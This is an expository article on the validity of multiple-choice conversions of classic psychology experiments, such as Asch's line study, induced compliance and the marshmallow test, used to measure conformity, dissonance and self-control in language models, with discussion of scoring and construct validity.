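# Validity of Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Measuring Psychological Constructs in AI Agents

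## What a psychological experiment measures, and what a multiple-choice version is

In a multiple-choice psychological benchmark, an artificial intelligence (AI) system reads a short situation taken from a human psychology experiment and picks one of a few listed answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to study whether AI systems conform to a group, work out what other people believe, or wait for a larger reward. Most of these systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Whether researchers can learn anything about conformity or self-control from such a test depends on what the original experiment measured and how much of that the multiple-choice version preserves.

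### Asch's line experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch gathered groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom for what he told them was a test of visual judgement. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in full. The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single vertical line, the standard, and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3, one of which matched the standard. The students called out their answers in seat order. All but one of them were confederates, people working secretly with the experimenter. The remaining student didn't know this, and the others had left him the next-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

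A session had 18 comparisons and took about 20 minutes. The confederates answered correctly on six, which kept them believable. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. That line differed from the standard by ¾ to 1¾ inches. Across 123 students, 36.8% of the answers on critical trials were errors towards the majority. Another 37 students, who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else, erred 0.7% of the time.

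Students varied widely around the average. Of the 123, 29 never erred and six erred all twelve times. The error rate was 17.1% on the first critical trial and 54.5% on the fourth. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on social psychology's picture of human nature, points out that popular retellings tend to omit that nearly two thirds of the answers stayed correct. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports error rates of 3.6% against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, with little change in larger groups. When one partner answered truthfully, students erred about a quarter as often.

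In Asch's study, conformity is what psychologists call the *construct*, a psychological property that researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The *paradigm* is the standard set-up used to study it, here the cards, the confederates and the spoken answers. The *manipulation* is what the experimenter varies between conditions to produce an effect, here whether the student hears a unanimous wrong majority. The *response measure* is what the experimenter records, here the number of the line the student chooses.

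Researchers have to infer the construct from that number. Asch interviewed every student afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons for calling out the same wrong numbers. Some had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was following its first speaker like sheep, and went along anyway. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results.

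The inference is reasonable only because people judging alone made almost no errors. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, credit much of the experiment's success to a task so easy and natural for people that researchers could attribute wrong answers to the group. However, the students who judged alone wrote their answers down while the others spoke aloud, so the two conditions differed in more than the presence of a majority. Asch's neutral trials, in which the majority was right, largely resolve this problem. In those trials, the same 123 students who spoke aloud in front of the majority made three errors in 738 judgements.

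The last term is the *human baseline*, the human result in the paradigm, with which researchers compare a model's. It varies between studies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average of 25%. A model that errs on 30% of critical trials therefore conforms less than people by Asch's figure and more than people by the meta-analysis. Bose (2026), who tests language models on several classic experiments in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, fixed the baseline at about 37% before collecting any data, which at least rules out choosing the more convenient figure afterwards.

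### The same experiment as text

A language model that takes only text cannot look at a card. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, got round this by drawing each line as a row of equals signs, four to a unit of length. Asch's first critical comparison had a standard of 3 inches and comparison lines of 3¾, 4¼ and 3 inches. At four signs to the inch it becomes an item like this:

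```
Standard   ============

A          ===============
B          =================
C          ============

Other people taking part have answered:
1: A   2: A   3: A   4: A   5: A   6: A   7: A

Which line is as long as the standard?
Reply with one letter: A, B or C.
```

For the alone condition, the experimenter deletes the two lines about other people. A model that picks C without those lines and A when they are included shows the same pattern of answers as Asch's yielding students. Soffer and colleagues run the alone condition first and keep only the items the model gets right. They then present each remaining item again in a fresh session, with seven scripted answers added. Their scoring is a little stricter than Asch's because they count only the majority's letter, while he counted every error on a critical trial. They tested twelve freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma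 and Qwen families, all older and much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026.

A *conversion* is a human experiment rewritten so that an AI model can take it. Asch's experiment was already multiple-choice, since his students chose among three numbered lines. The conversion removes everything around that choice, including the sight of the lines, the room, the voices, and the prospect of disagreeing out loud with people the student might meet again.

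The item above belongs to a *fixed protocol*, a test in which every model gets the same prewritten items and its answers do not change what comes next. The original experiment also resembled a fixed protocol, because the leading confederate read his answers from a small card and nothing the student said could alter them. In an *interactive version*, the system's own actions determine what it sees next. An interactive line test might put several AI systems in a shared chat channel and let the one under test question Participant 3, write a short program to count the equals signs, or wait until the others have answered.

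Moves like these require an *agent*, which is a language model plus software that lets it act over several steps. This software, the *scaffold*, supplies the model's memory, tools and means of acting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness and defines an agentic model as the model plus its harness. The line item barely uses a scaffold, because the model just receives the item and returns one letter. Soffer and colleagues present their work as a study of multi-agent systems, but they acknowledge that the simulated peers are scripted and never interact with the model. A result from such an item is therefore evidence about how a model replies to a text, and showing that it carries over to an agent at work requires separate evidence.

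### Knowledge tests, questionnaires and experiments

Quite different instruments can use a list of lettered options, and the Bern replication contains three of them. Franzen and Mader gave their participants six picture puzzles, each with one correct symbol to pick out of eight. AI researchers would call this a *knowledge test*, in a broad sense that includes reasoning, because every item has a right answer and the score is the number correct. The participants also filled in a self-esteem *questionnaire* of ten statements, each with four answers from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". None of these answers is correct, and the score summarises the respondent's self-description. The line task was an *experiment*, whose result is a difference between conditions, in this case between how people answer when the group is wrong and how they answer when it is right or absent.

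The three were not interchangeable. In the Bern sample as a whole, neither the puzzle score nor self-esteem had a statistically significant relation to how often a person followed the group. Of the broad personality traits measured by questionnaire, only openness had one.

The distinction is harder to see with a language model, because the same software presents all three and every reply is a letter. The line item is especially easy to misread because it has a right answer, C, so a program can mark it like a school exam item and report the percentage correct. The experiment, however, measures how much the group changes that percentage. Suppose two models each choose C on 63% of the critical items. Working alone, one of them chooses C 99% of the time, while the other miscounts equals signs and chooses C 63% of the time. A ranking by accuracy under pressure would show a tie, although the group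 lowered one model's accuracy by 36 percentage points and had no net effect on the other's.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou build the difference into their score. They replace the lines with sentences that have a missing word and ask a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times alone and 100 times after a made-up group has answered. If the model chose the group's word k₀ times out of N₀ valid answers alone, and kₙ times out of Nₙ with n other participants, the conformity shift is

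Δₙ = kₙ/Nₙ − k₀/N₀.

Calculated the same way, Asch's result is 36.8 − 0.7, or about 36 points. The six models in the study were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Most were older or cheaper than their makers' best models. All six shifted towards the group on at least some kinds of question.

Habits from AI benchmarking make the confusion worse. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts benchmarking with psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Benchmark builders mainly want to rank models on tasks and often leave the underlying ability loosely defined, whereas psychometricians define the construct first and then have to produce evidence that the test measures it. A multiple-choice version of Asch's experiment looks like a benchmark but is meant to measure a psychological construct,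 so it needs the same kind of evidence. Another reason for care, given in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), is that behavioural experiments often involve dilemmas and actions, and what people do sometimes contradicts what they answer.

### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same test-taker about the same score when repeated under the same conditions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Theorists disagree about what validity is, but nearly everyone accepts that reliability does not guarantee validity.

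A model that answers A whenever it cannot work out a question would appear to conform in a line test where the scripted majority always says A. If it could not compare lines drawn as rows of equals signs, it would answer A every time in a hundred repetitions. The resulting score of 100% conformity would be perfectly reliable but would not measure conformity, because the model would have answered A without the majority. Asch guarded against the human equivalent by moving the correct line among the three positions and by having other students judge alone.

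This sort of repeatability takes little effort to achieve with language models. Soffer and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random each reply is, to zero, so that a model picks its most probable answer every time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou keep the randomness and use the repetitions to estimate how often each answer comes up. Both procedures can make a score stable, but they don't show what it measures.

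### Why researchers use the format, and where it came from

The practical case for multiple choice is strong because experiments with people take so much time and labour. Asch needed a room full of trained confederates to observe one student for 20 minutes. He also had to discard students who grew suspicious and ask everyone to keep the secret. Franzen and Mader employed three teams of seven student assistants over about six weeks to test 210 participants, and paid each participant at least 20 francs. By contrast, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou analysed 197,976 answers, and Bose, working alone, released 41,904 trials.

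Nobody has to judge the replies, either, because a program reads the letter. Soffer and colleagues could interpret all but 0.1% of theirs, and Bose computes every statistic mechanically from the logs. Every model can also receive exactly the same test, whereas each of Asch's students received a slightly different one. Experimenters can control a manipulation more tightly than they could with human confederates. When Soffer and colleagues change who the other participants are, they alter only the labels and one sentence of instructions in the prompt.

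The format developed in work on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that is now many generations out of date. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave it twelve short scenarios from the psychological literature. *Language models and psychological sciences*, a 2023 article, calls their study the first systematic use of cognitive psychology's methods on language models. One scenario introduces Linda, who is outspoken and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. GPT-3 chose the second description, as people commonly do, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Where a scenario offered only the correct answer and the usual human mistake, Binz and Schulz added a third option that was neither, since either of the original two would have counted as human-like.

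GPT-3 gave six correct answers out of twelve, and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make. Binz and Schulz still did not conclude that it would pass for a human participant, because its training data probably included these scenarios or similar ones, and small changes caused it to make mistakes. In a logic puzzle about four cards, for example, listing the same cards in a different order changed which ones it turned over. They therefore went on to tasks that a program generated trial by trial. In one of them, GPT-3 chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw the payoff of each choice before making the next, so this task was already interactive. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to further effects. It reports four in GPT-3, including priming, but not anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate toward it.

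Aher and colleagues wrote text versions of four studies and ran them on several OpenAI models up to GPT-4, all now old. One was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells people to give a stranger electric shocks. Some of the studies used a "k-choice prompt", in which the program lists k permitted endings for a text and reads the probability the model assigns to each. They called the total probability of the permitted endings the "validity rate", which shows whether the model keeps to the answer format, not whether the test has construct validity.

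Aher and colleagues were also testing something different from what most later conversions test. They varied the names in the text so that a single model stood in for many different people, then checked whether the simulated crowd behaved like a real one. In three of the studies, the more recent models reproduced the human finding. In the fourth, which asked for estimates of obscure quantities, most of the participants simulated by some newer models gave the exact melting point of aluminium, as no real crowd would. Those models failed to imitate people, but the result doesn't show how they would behave when answering as themselves. Bose's study puts the experiments to the model directly, and Bose adds that producing the human pattern of answers does not show that a model has the human bias.

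## How an experiment is turned into a multiple-choice test

Asch's line task was already multiple-choice, but in other experiments participants press a key as fast as they can, lie to a stranger, or sit alone and try not to eat a marshmallow. Converting such an experiment means deciding what a model will read and answer instead. The conversion takes about seven steps, from choosing an effect to choosing a human result for comparison, and each step can remove something essential to the original experiment.

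### From the published study to the prompt

The researcher starts by choosing an effect, a difference between conditions that the paradigm reliably produces in people. If the human finding is doubtful, a model's failure to show it is hard to interpret. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, describe HumanStudy-Bench, a platform that rebuilds published experiments for language models. They score only findings that later studies with people support. They also require a full record of the materials and a countable outcome, and they exclude experiments that depend on physiological equipment. These rules are sensible, but they favour experiments that were already close to questionnaires. People in the twelve chosen studies mostly picked an option, gave a rating or named a number, so good results would reveal little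 about converting an experiment that depends on reaction times.

Next, the test writer has to describe the stimuli in words, and the description can give away the answer. In the Stroop test, people see a colour word such as RED printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour, which is difficult because they can't help reading the word. A model that receives the text "the word RED in blue ink" only has to copy the word "blue".

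The experimenter then replaces whatever differed between the human conditions with a difference in text. In a 1994 bargaining study, students at the University of Iowa divided $5 or $10 with an anonymous partner, some for real money and some hypothetically. When the partner could not refuse, students gave away more if the money was hypothetical. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) keeps the paid and unpaid conditions but makes no payments, so the model divides imaginary money in both and only the description differs. If the model gives away less in the "paid" condition, it has responded to a statement about money, since it had no money to lose in either condition.

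Offering only a list of options also limits what a participant can express. In Liu and colleagues' version of another Asch experiment, on first impressions, the participant reads a list of someone's traits, describes the person, and then picks between paired words such as "generous" and "ungenerous". A multiple-choice test would have to leave out the description.

People remember earlier trials, but a language model has only the text it receives, so researchers must decide how much of the session to show it. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a framework for interactive psychological tasks, lets them show the model the whole session, the last six events, six events that the software retrieves, summaries of earlier episodes, or no history. A single multiple-choice item usually comes with no history, so it cannot show effects that build up over trials, such as the rise in Asch's error rate between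 the first and fourth critical trials.

Instructions, sampling and parsing can also change the result. All the prompts in HumanStudy-Bench include the lines "Be concise. Do not add extra explanations unless explicitly asked", which discourage a model from working through a problem in its reply. When Liu and colleagues reworded their prompts without changing the content, their main agreement score moved by up to 8.8 percentage points. When they varied the temperature for Gemma 4 26b, a small Google model, the score ranged from 0.43 to 0.51 under one set of instructions, with no steady trend. Parsing can also erase differences between answers. Liu and colleagues use a second language model to put free-text answers into the required format, and it may record a hesitant "probably 40" and a confident "40" as the same answer.

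The last step is to choose a statistic and a human baseline. Published papers often report only averages and the results of statistical tests, so a researcher who relies on them can compare the size of an effect but cannot check whether a model's answers vary the way individual people's answers do.

### When the original response was not a choice

Some response measures have no real counterpart in text. The time a model takes to reply depends largely on how much it writes and on the computers that run it, so it cannot stand in for a person's reaction time. Whoever converts the experiment has to record something else, as in these four examples.

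| Test | Response measure in people | A text substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop test | Extra time to name the ink when the word names another colour | Share of ink colours the model names correctly | The conflict between reading and naming |
| Implicit association test | Difference in sorting speed when two categories share a key | Which group the model pairs with a pleasant word | Speed, the supposed sign of associations people do not report |
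| Delay-of-gratification test | Time a child waits beside a treat | Choice between one treat now and two later | The wait and the temptation |
| Balloon risk task | Number of pumps before a person banks the winnings from a balloon that may burst | A number of pumps stated in advance | The decision after each pump, and the winnings at risk |

The third substitution is the most misleading because the multiple-choice version of the classic delay test records only which reward is preferred and leaves out the waiting. In the original test, a child says which reward it would prefer and then starts waiting. The experimenter wants to measure differences in how long children hold out, which can be large even among children who all prefer two treats.

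The balloon task loses less in conversion than the other tasks if the test allows several steps. A program can report after each pump whether the balloon has burst and let the model decide again. This interactive version cannot be reduced to a single item with lettered answers.

### A worked example: induced compliance

*Cognitive dissonance* is Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. They often reduce it by changing the belief. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who, faced with evidence that smoking is harmful, may attack the evidence or recall a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

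In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory on students who had just spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. The experimenter offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, an interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been. The students who had lied for $1 gave higher ratings than either the control group or the students who had received $20. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie and $1 was not, so the $1 students resolved the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

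The construct here is dissonance, the manipulation is the size of the payment, and the response measure is the rating. Participants lie between the manipulation and the rating, and without the lie they would have no conflict to resolve. Psychologists call this paradigm *induced compliance*. In a common later form, participants write an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenter varies whether they believe they chose to write it. People's attitudes shift more, or only, when they feel they chose.

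*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted the essay form for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model far behind the strongest models of late 2026. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays favourable to Vladimir Putin, 50 unfavourable ones, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. The experimenters then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should answer from its broad knowledge, not from the essay. It rated Putin on four seven-point scales and explained each rating in its own words. The main analysis combined the numbers with the verbal answers because the two did not always agree. GPT-4o sometimes described Putin as "Slightly to Somewhat Bad", equivalent to 2.5 on the scale, but gave the number 3.5.

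Lehr and colleagues report the essays' effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Compared with the control essay, the favourable essay raised GPT-4o's opinion of Putin (*d* = 2.16) and the unfavourable one lowered it (*d* = 1.80). These effects are well above those usual in human dissonance experiments, but the comparison is shaky because the 50 replies in each group came from a single model. If those replies varied less than the answers of 50 different people would, the same shift in opinion would produce a larger *d*.

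A simpler explanation for the shift than dissonance is that a model predicting what comes next is more likely to praise Putin if the earlier text praises him. Lehr and colleagues call this a "context window effect", after the text a model can take into account at once. They argued that this effect should not depend on whether the model had chosen the essay, and tested this in a second study of 900 sessions, 150 per condition. In half of the sessions they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, and in the other half they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. Relative to the control, the favourable essay raised GPT-4o's opinion of Putin by 2.01 without a choice and by 2.75 with one. The unfavourable essay lowered it by 1.37 without a choice and by 1.83 with one.

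Lehr and colleagues also checked whether the result arose because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice. They had Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model, rate the 600 essays about Putin, and adjusting for its ratings barely changed the result. The evidence is weaker for the unfavourable essays, where the choice and no-choice conditions differed by only 0.25, which was not statistically significant in the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to choice making every evaluation slightly more positive, and their fuller analysis found a significant effect of choice for both essays in both kinds of answer.

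They concluded that GPT-4o has an analogue of human selfhood. A commentary by other researchers, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argues that this conclusion misunderstands what language models are, and that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

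The critics' point about prompts applies to the conversion, because a person's freedom to choose is part of their situation, whereas GPT-4o's was a few different sentences in the text. The experiment shows that those sentences changed the ratings. Researchers would have to find the same result with many wordings of the offer and the order before they could attribute the change to choice itself. Dissonance theory also predicts a change of opinion when an essay contradicts what its writer believes. If GPT-4o already had a low opinion of Putin, the unfavourable essay did not contradict it, so the theory would not explain why that opinion still fell.

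Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, got a different result when they rebuilt the peg-turning experiment as a simulation with free-text responses. They used Gemma 2, another old model. The simulated participant reads that it has turned 48 pegs over and over for half an hour and that the experimenter will pay $5 for the lie. On its own, Gemma 2 did not change its attitude in any condition. It did when a scaffold prompted it to look for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour and then choose a way to resolve them. These prompts suggested changing an attitude as one solution, so the result shows that Festinger's theory can run as a program but is not evidence that Gemma 2 experiences dissonance or anything like it.

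Both conversions let the model write freely. A purely multiple-choice version of the essay experiment might look like this:

```
A research team asked you for an essay about Vladimir Putin.
They said you could freely choose which kind to write, but
that a favourable essay would be more useful to them.
You wrote a favourable essay.
```

How good or bad a leader is Putin?

1  Very bad             5  Somewhat good
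2  Bad                  6  Good
3  Somewhat bad         7  Very good
4  Neither

Reply with one number.
```

For the no-choice condition, the experimenter replaces the second sentence with "They ordered you to write a favourable one." The item keeps the topic, the manipulation and a seven-point scale, and a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes. But in Festinger's theory, a person's attitude changes because they have done something that conflicts with it. The model has not written an essay; it has only read that it did, and the absence of an essay from the text it receives is a reason to doubt this.

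If a model gave a higher rating in the free-choice condition, it might just have inferred that someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him. An unchanged rating would not be evidence against dissonance either, because the item never created a conflict. This problem arose when the converter replaced an act with a sentence describing one. The numbered answers did not cause it, since GPT-4o also gave numbers on a fixed scale.

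Another option is to paste a finished essay into the prompt and tell half the models that they wrote it earlier and the other half that a stranger did. Every model would then get the same items, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the shift comes from having favourable text in the prompt. The models still wouldn't have written the essay themselves.

### HumanStudy-Bench

Most conversions are one-off jobs. HumanStudy-Bench makes the process routine, with four steps that Liu and colleagues call filter, extract, execute and evaluate:

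1. **Filter.** A language model checks candidate papers against the inclusion rules, and human reviewers make the decision. About 100 candidates yielded twelve studies.
2. **Extract.** A language model pulls out the conditions, materials, statistical tests and human results. Reviewers correct its output.
3. **Execute.** A program presents the trials to as many simulated participants as the original study had people, and stores each answer.
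4. **Evaluate.** Ordinary statistical code repeats the original analysis on the models' answers and compares the outcome with the published one.

Four of the twelve source studies concern individual judgement: the false consensus effect (overestimating how many people share one's choices), anchoring, framing, and judging probability by how typical something looks. Another four use strategic games, which are guessing a fraction or multiple of the average guess, the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and trust. The last four come from social psychology and examine whether people see a harmful side effect as intentional, how single traits affect a first impression, favouritism between arbitrary groups, and students' mistaken beliefs about how comfortable their peers are with campus drinking. Responses include choices, ratings, amounts of money and numerical estimates, so the benchmark is only partly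 multiple-choice.

Liu and colleagues score each model in two ways. The *Probability Alignment Score* (PAS) asks whether the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion about an effect. For each statistical test, they calculate a Bayes factor, B, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. Treating both possibilities as equally likely beforehand, they convert it into a probability that the effect exists, π = B/(1 + B). With πₕ for the humans and πₐ for the model,

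PAS = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ).

The first term is the probability that humans and the model both have the effect, and the second is the probability that neither does. In the false consensus study, the human evidence is so strong that πₕ is practically 1. If a model's answers gave B = 0.15, then πₐ would be 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13, and the PAS would be about the same. If an effect has a direction, the benchmark also separates positive from negative effects, so a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero.

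The *Effect Consistency Score* (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects across tests:

ECS = 2ρσₐσₕ / (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effect sizes, and ρ is the correlation between the model's effect sizes and the humans'. A model whose effects were all ten times too large could have a perfect correlation, but the denominator would lower its ECS. The score reaches 1 only if every effect is the same size in the model as in humans.

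Liu and colleagues tested ten models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 26b, GPT-5 Nano, GPT OSS 20b and 120b, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 Next 80b. All were older or cheaper than the strongest models of late 2026. Each model took the tests with no role, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with a demographic profile, and with a profile plus a life story. They call each combination of model and prompt design an agent, although the four designs differ only in how they describe the participant.

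Agreement with people was modest. GPT-5 Nano had the highest PAS (0.589, with a life story) and the highest ECS (0.292, with the plain role-play instruction). A simulated repeat of the human studies, which took the published effects as true, scored 0.848 on PAS and 0.972 on ECS. Where people showed an effect in one direction, half of the models' results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the results in the same direction as people's, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size. Telling a model to act as a human participant did not help overall, since it improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15 others.

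A low score does not always mean that the conversion or the model is poor. In the framing study, people preferred the safe option when outcomes were described as gains and the risky option when the same outcomes were described as losses. Most of the models chose the safe option both times. The benchmark counts this as a failure because it evaluates models as stand-ins for people, as Aher and colleagues' study does. A researcher studying the models themselves would treat it as a finding.

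The scoring rule also matters. The technical report and the later paper cover the same studies, models and participant descriptions but average the PAS differently, among other changes. Gemini 3 Flash with a demographic profile ranks first in the report, while GPT-5 Nano with a life story ranks first in the paper.

### Copying the task or redesigning it

Researchers converting an experiment can stay as close as possible to the original procedure or design a new task to measure the same construct. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, advise researchers to consider the model's *umwelt*, a term biologists use for the world as a particular animal perceives it. For a language model, the term covers how it perceives and interacts with the world. They argue that this affects which tasks researchers can meaningfully give a model, and they treat converting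 non-textual tasks as a separate design problem. By this standard, a faithful transcription can still be a bad test if the model doesn't perceive what made the task work on people.

Copying an experiment closely works well when the experiment depends on the order of events. In a reversal-learning task, a participant learns which response to each stimulus is rewarded, and then the rules switch. A participant who has worked out the underlying structure responds correctly even to stimuli that have not yet appeared since the switch. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) writes out each session as a sequence of stimuli, actions and outcomes. This pattern of responses can still appear in text because it depends on which events have already occurred. Even some perceptual experiments convert well, as *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination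 in LLMs* (2025) reports for classic tasks in which participants estimate a length, location, distance or duration.

Other tasks depend on things the written procedure doesn't mention. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that many psychological tasks contain implicit assumptions and cultural context that do not transfer cleanly to machines. The peg-turning experiment depends on participants being bored by an hour of the task and uncomfortable lying to a stranger, and copying out the instructions doesn't create either condition. It may then be better to redesign the task, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did when they replaced Asch's lines with missing words.

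A redesigned experiment may need a new human baseline. Asch's error rate comes from students comparing lines and may not hold for people filling in missing words. Researchers can get a new baseline by giving the new text to human participants as well.

The other drawback is that experimenters can keep adjusting the task. Matyas and colleagues refined their simulation by hand until it reliably reproduced the known human results. In early versions, for example, every simulated participant waited in the same café before the experiment, which created unintended dissonance in some of them, so they gave each participant a different starting place. They document these changes and consider them part of the method, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a theory leaves unspecified. When the aim is to test what a model is like, though, a human-like result is weak evidence if the experimenter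 kept changing the task until it appeared. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenter settled the wording on one set of items and then tested the model on new ones.

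## What it would take for both versions to measure the same construct

Suppose a researcher fixes the wording in advance, gives a model the converted experiment, and finds the same difference between conditions that people show. The natural conclusion is that the model's score measures what the human score measures. If C is the construct, the argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The original paradigm measures C in people.
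2. The conversion keeps the features through which the paradigm engages C.
3. Something in the model plays the role that C plays in people.
4. Nothing else explains the score.

Therefore, the score measures C in the model.

The argument that a multiple-choice version of Asch's experiment measures the same construct as the original has four premises: the students' errors reflected conformity, a printed list of other people's answers preserves whatever influenced the students, the model has something that works as conformity does in people, and the model does not simply favour the letter A. If any of these is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion could still happen to be true. A researcher who is 80% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

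Researchers have to rule out rival explanations for a score one at a time, such as a preference for certain answer positions or recognition of a famous experiment, because they can't show directly that nothing else explains it. The other premises need different evidence, because a model could have no such preference, take a test it had never seen, and still get a score that measured something other than the intended construct.

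### What the marshmallow test measures in children

The best-known test of delayed gratification is the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel developed in the late 1960s. A child waits alone for an adult to return with the larger treat. Mischel's team found that children who waited longer later had higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and a lower body mass index. Many people concluded that the test measures a capacity for self-control that shapes the rest of a person's life.

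Dolan (2024), in *An iconic psychology test just took a massive hit to its credibility*, describes a follow-up with a larger and more varied sample. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of California, Irvine, compared how long 702 American children waited at age four and a half with how they were doing at 26. Waiting time correlated at 0.17 with education and −0.17 with BMI, accounting for about 3% of the variation in each. It was not significantly related to the other seven outcomes, including earnings, depression and impulsive behaviour. Adjusting for the children's demographic background reduced the education figure to 0.04. Adjusting for their early home environment as well reduced the BMI figure to −0.07, and neither figure was then statistically significant.

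One weakness of the follow-up is that the researchers stopped the test after seven minutes, when 56% of the children were still waiting. They found no sign that this cutoff had hidden larger effects. In an exploratory analysis that recorded only whether a child had waited the full seven minutes, waiting was still linked to lower BMI after all the adjustments.

The marshmallow test could measure self-control and still predict adult outcomes weakly, because a four-year-old's self-control might matter little two decades later. However, broader measures of childhood self-control, which rely largely on reports from people who know the child, do predict adult health, wealth and crime, even after researchers adjust for IQ and family background. If those reports and the marshmallow test measured the same thing, they should predict similar outcomes. Tyler Watts, one of the researchers, told Dolan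 that "all measures of 'self-control' are not created equally".

The marshmallow test may predict poorly partly because it is so short. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* describes a follow-up of Mischel's preschoolers, in which an index of 86 survey answers about self-control moderately predicted many adult outcomes. Adding the marshmallow result barely improved the predictions, but the researchers suggest that it was about as informative as any single component of the index. A multiple-choice test with one item per construct would have the same weakness.

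A test can predict an outcome and still leave it unclear which construct it measures. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* (Michaelson and Munakata, 2020) reanalysed data from the same long-running American study and found that children who waited longer had fewer behaviour problems as adolescents. Social support explained this link better than self-control did, which suggests that waiting time partly reflects a child's early surroundings.

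Experiments that change the child's situation give more direct evidence. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900, compared with 535 and 394 seconds in two conditions with failed commitments. The wish for approval matters too, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Motivated to Earn Social Approval Over Treats, Study Suggests*. In one experiment, 10% of the children waited 15 minutes for a second sticker when they believed that the researcher would not know if they left early, compared with 40% when they had to ring a bell before leaving.

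The marshmallow test probably measures self-control to some extent, since even a child who trusts the adult or wants to impress her may need self-control to sit beside a treat. But someone converting the test to text has no clearly defined construct to reproduce. If they write that the experimenter always keeps her word, they remove differences in trust, which seem to be part of what the original measures. If they leave that out and a model takes the single treat, its choice may reflect doubt about the offer rather than a lack of self-control. If a model's choices matched the children's, they would match the result of a mixture of influences that psychologists have not fully separated.

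Other human tests have similar problems. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers have tested it as the concept's inventors recommended.

### Social pressure and sentences about it

An experiment that is sound in humans may produce the same effect in a model for a different reason. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a prompt that reads "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" A model may well choose X more often after this prompt. Social pressure works on people through concerns such as status, belonging and avoiding exclusion. In a model, the first sentence may just make agreement more probable, because statements of agreement often follow one another in the text it learned from. Both explanations predict the same difference between conditions.

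Researchers who study causal claims therefore apply construct validity to manipulations as well as to scores. A manipulation has construct validity if it is a fair instance of the cause named in the conclusion. Here the conclusion is about social pressure, so the sentence the experimenter added has to be a fair instance of social pressure.

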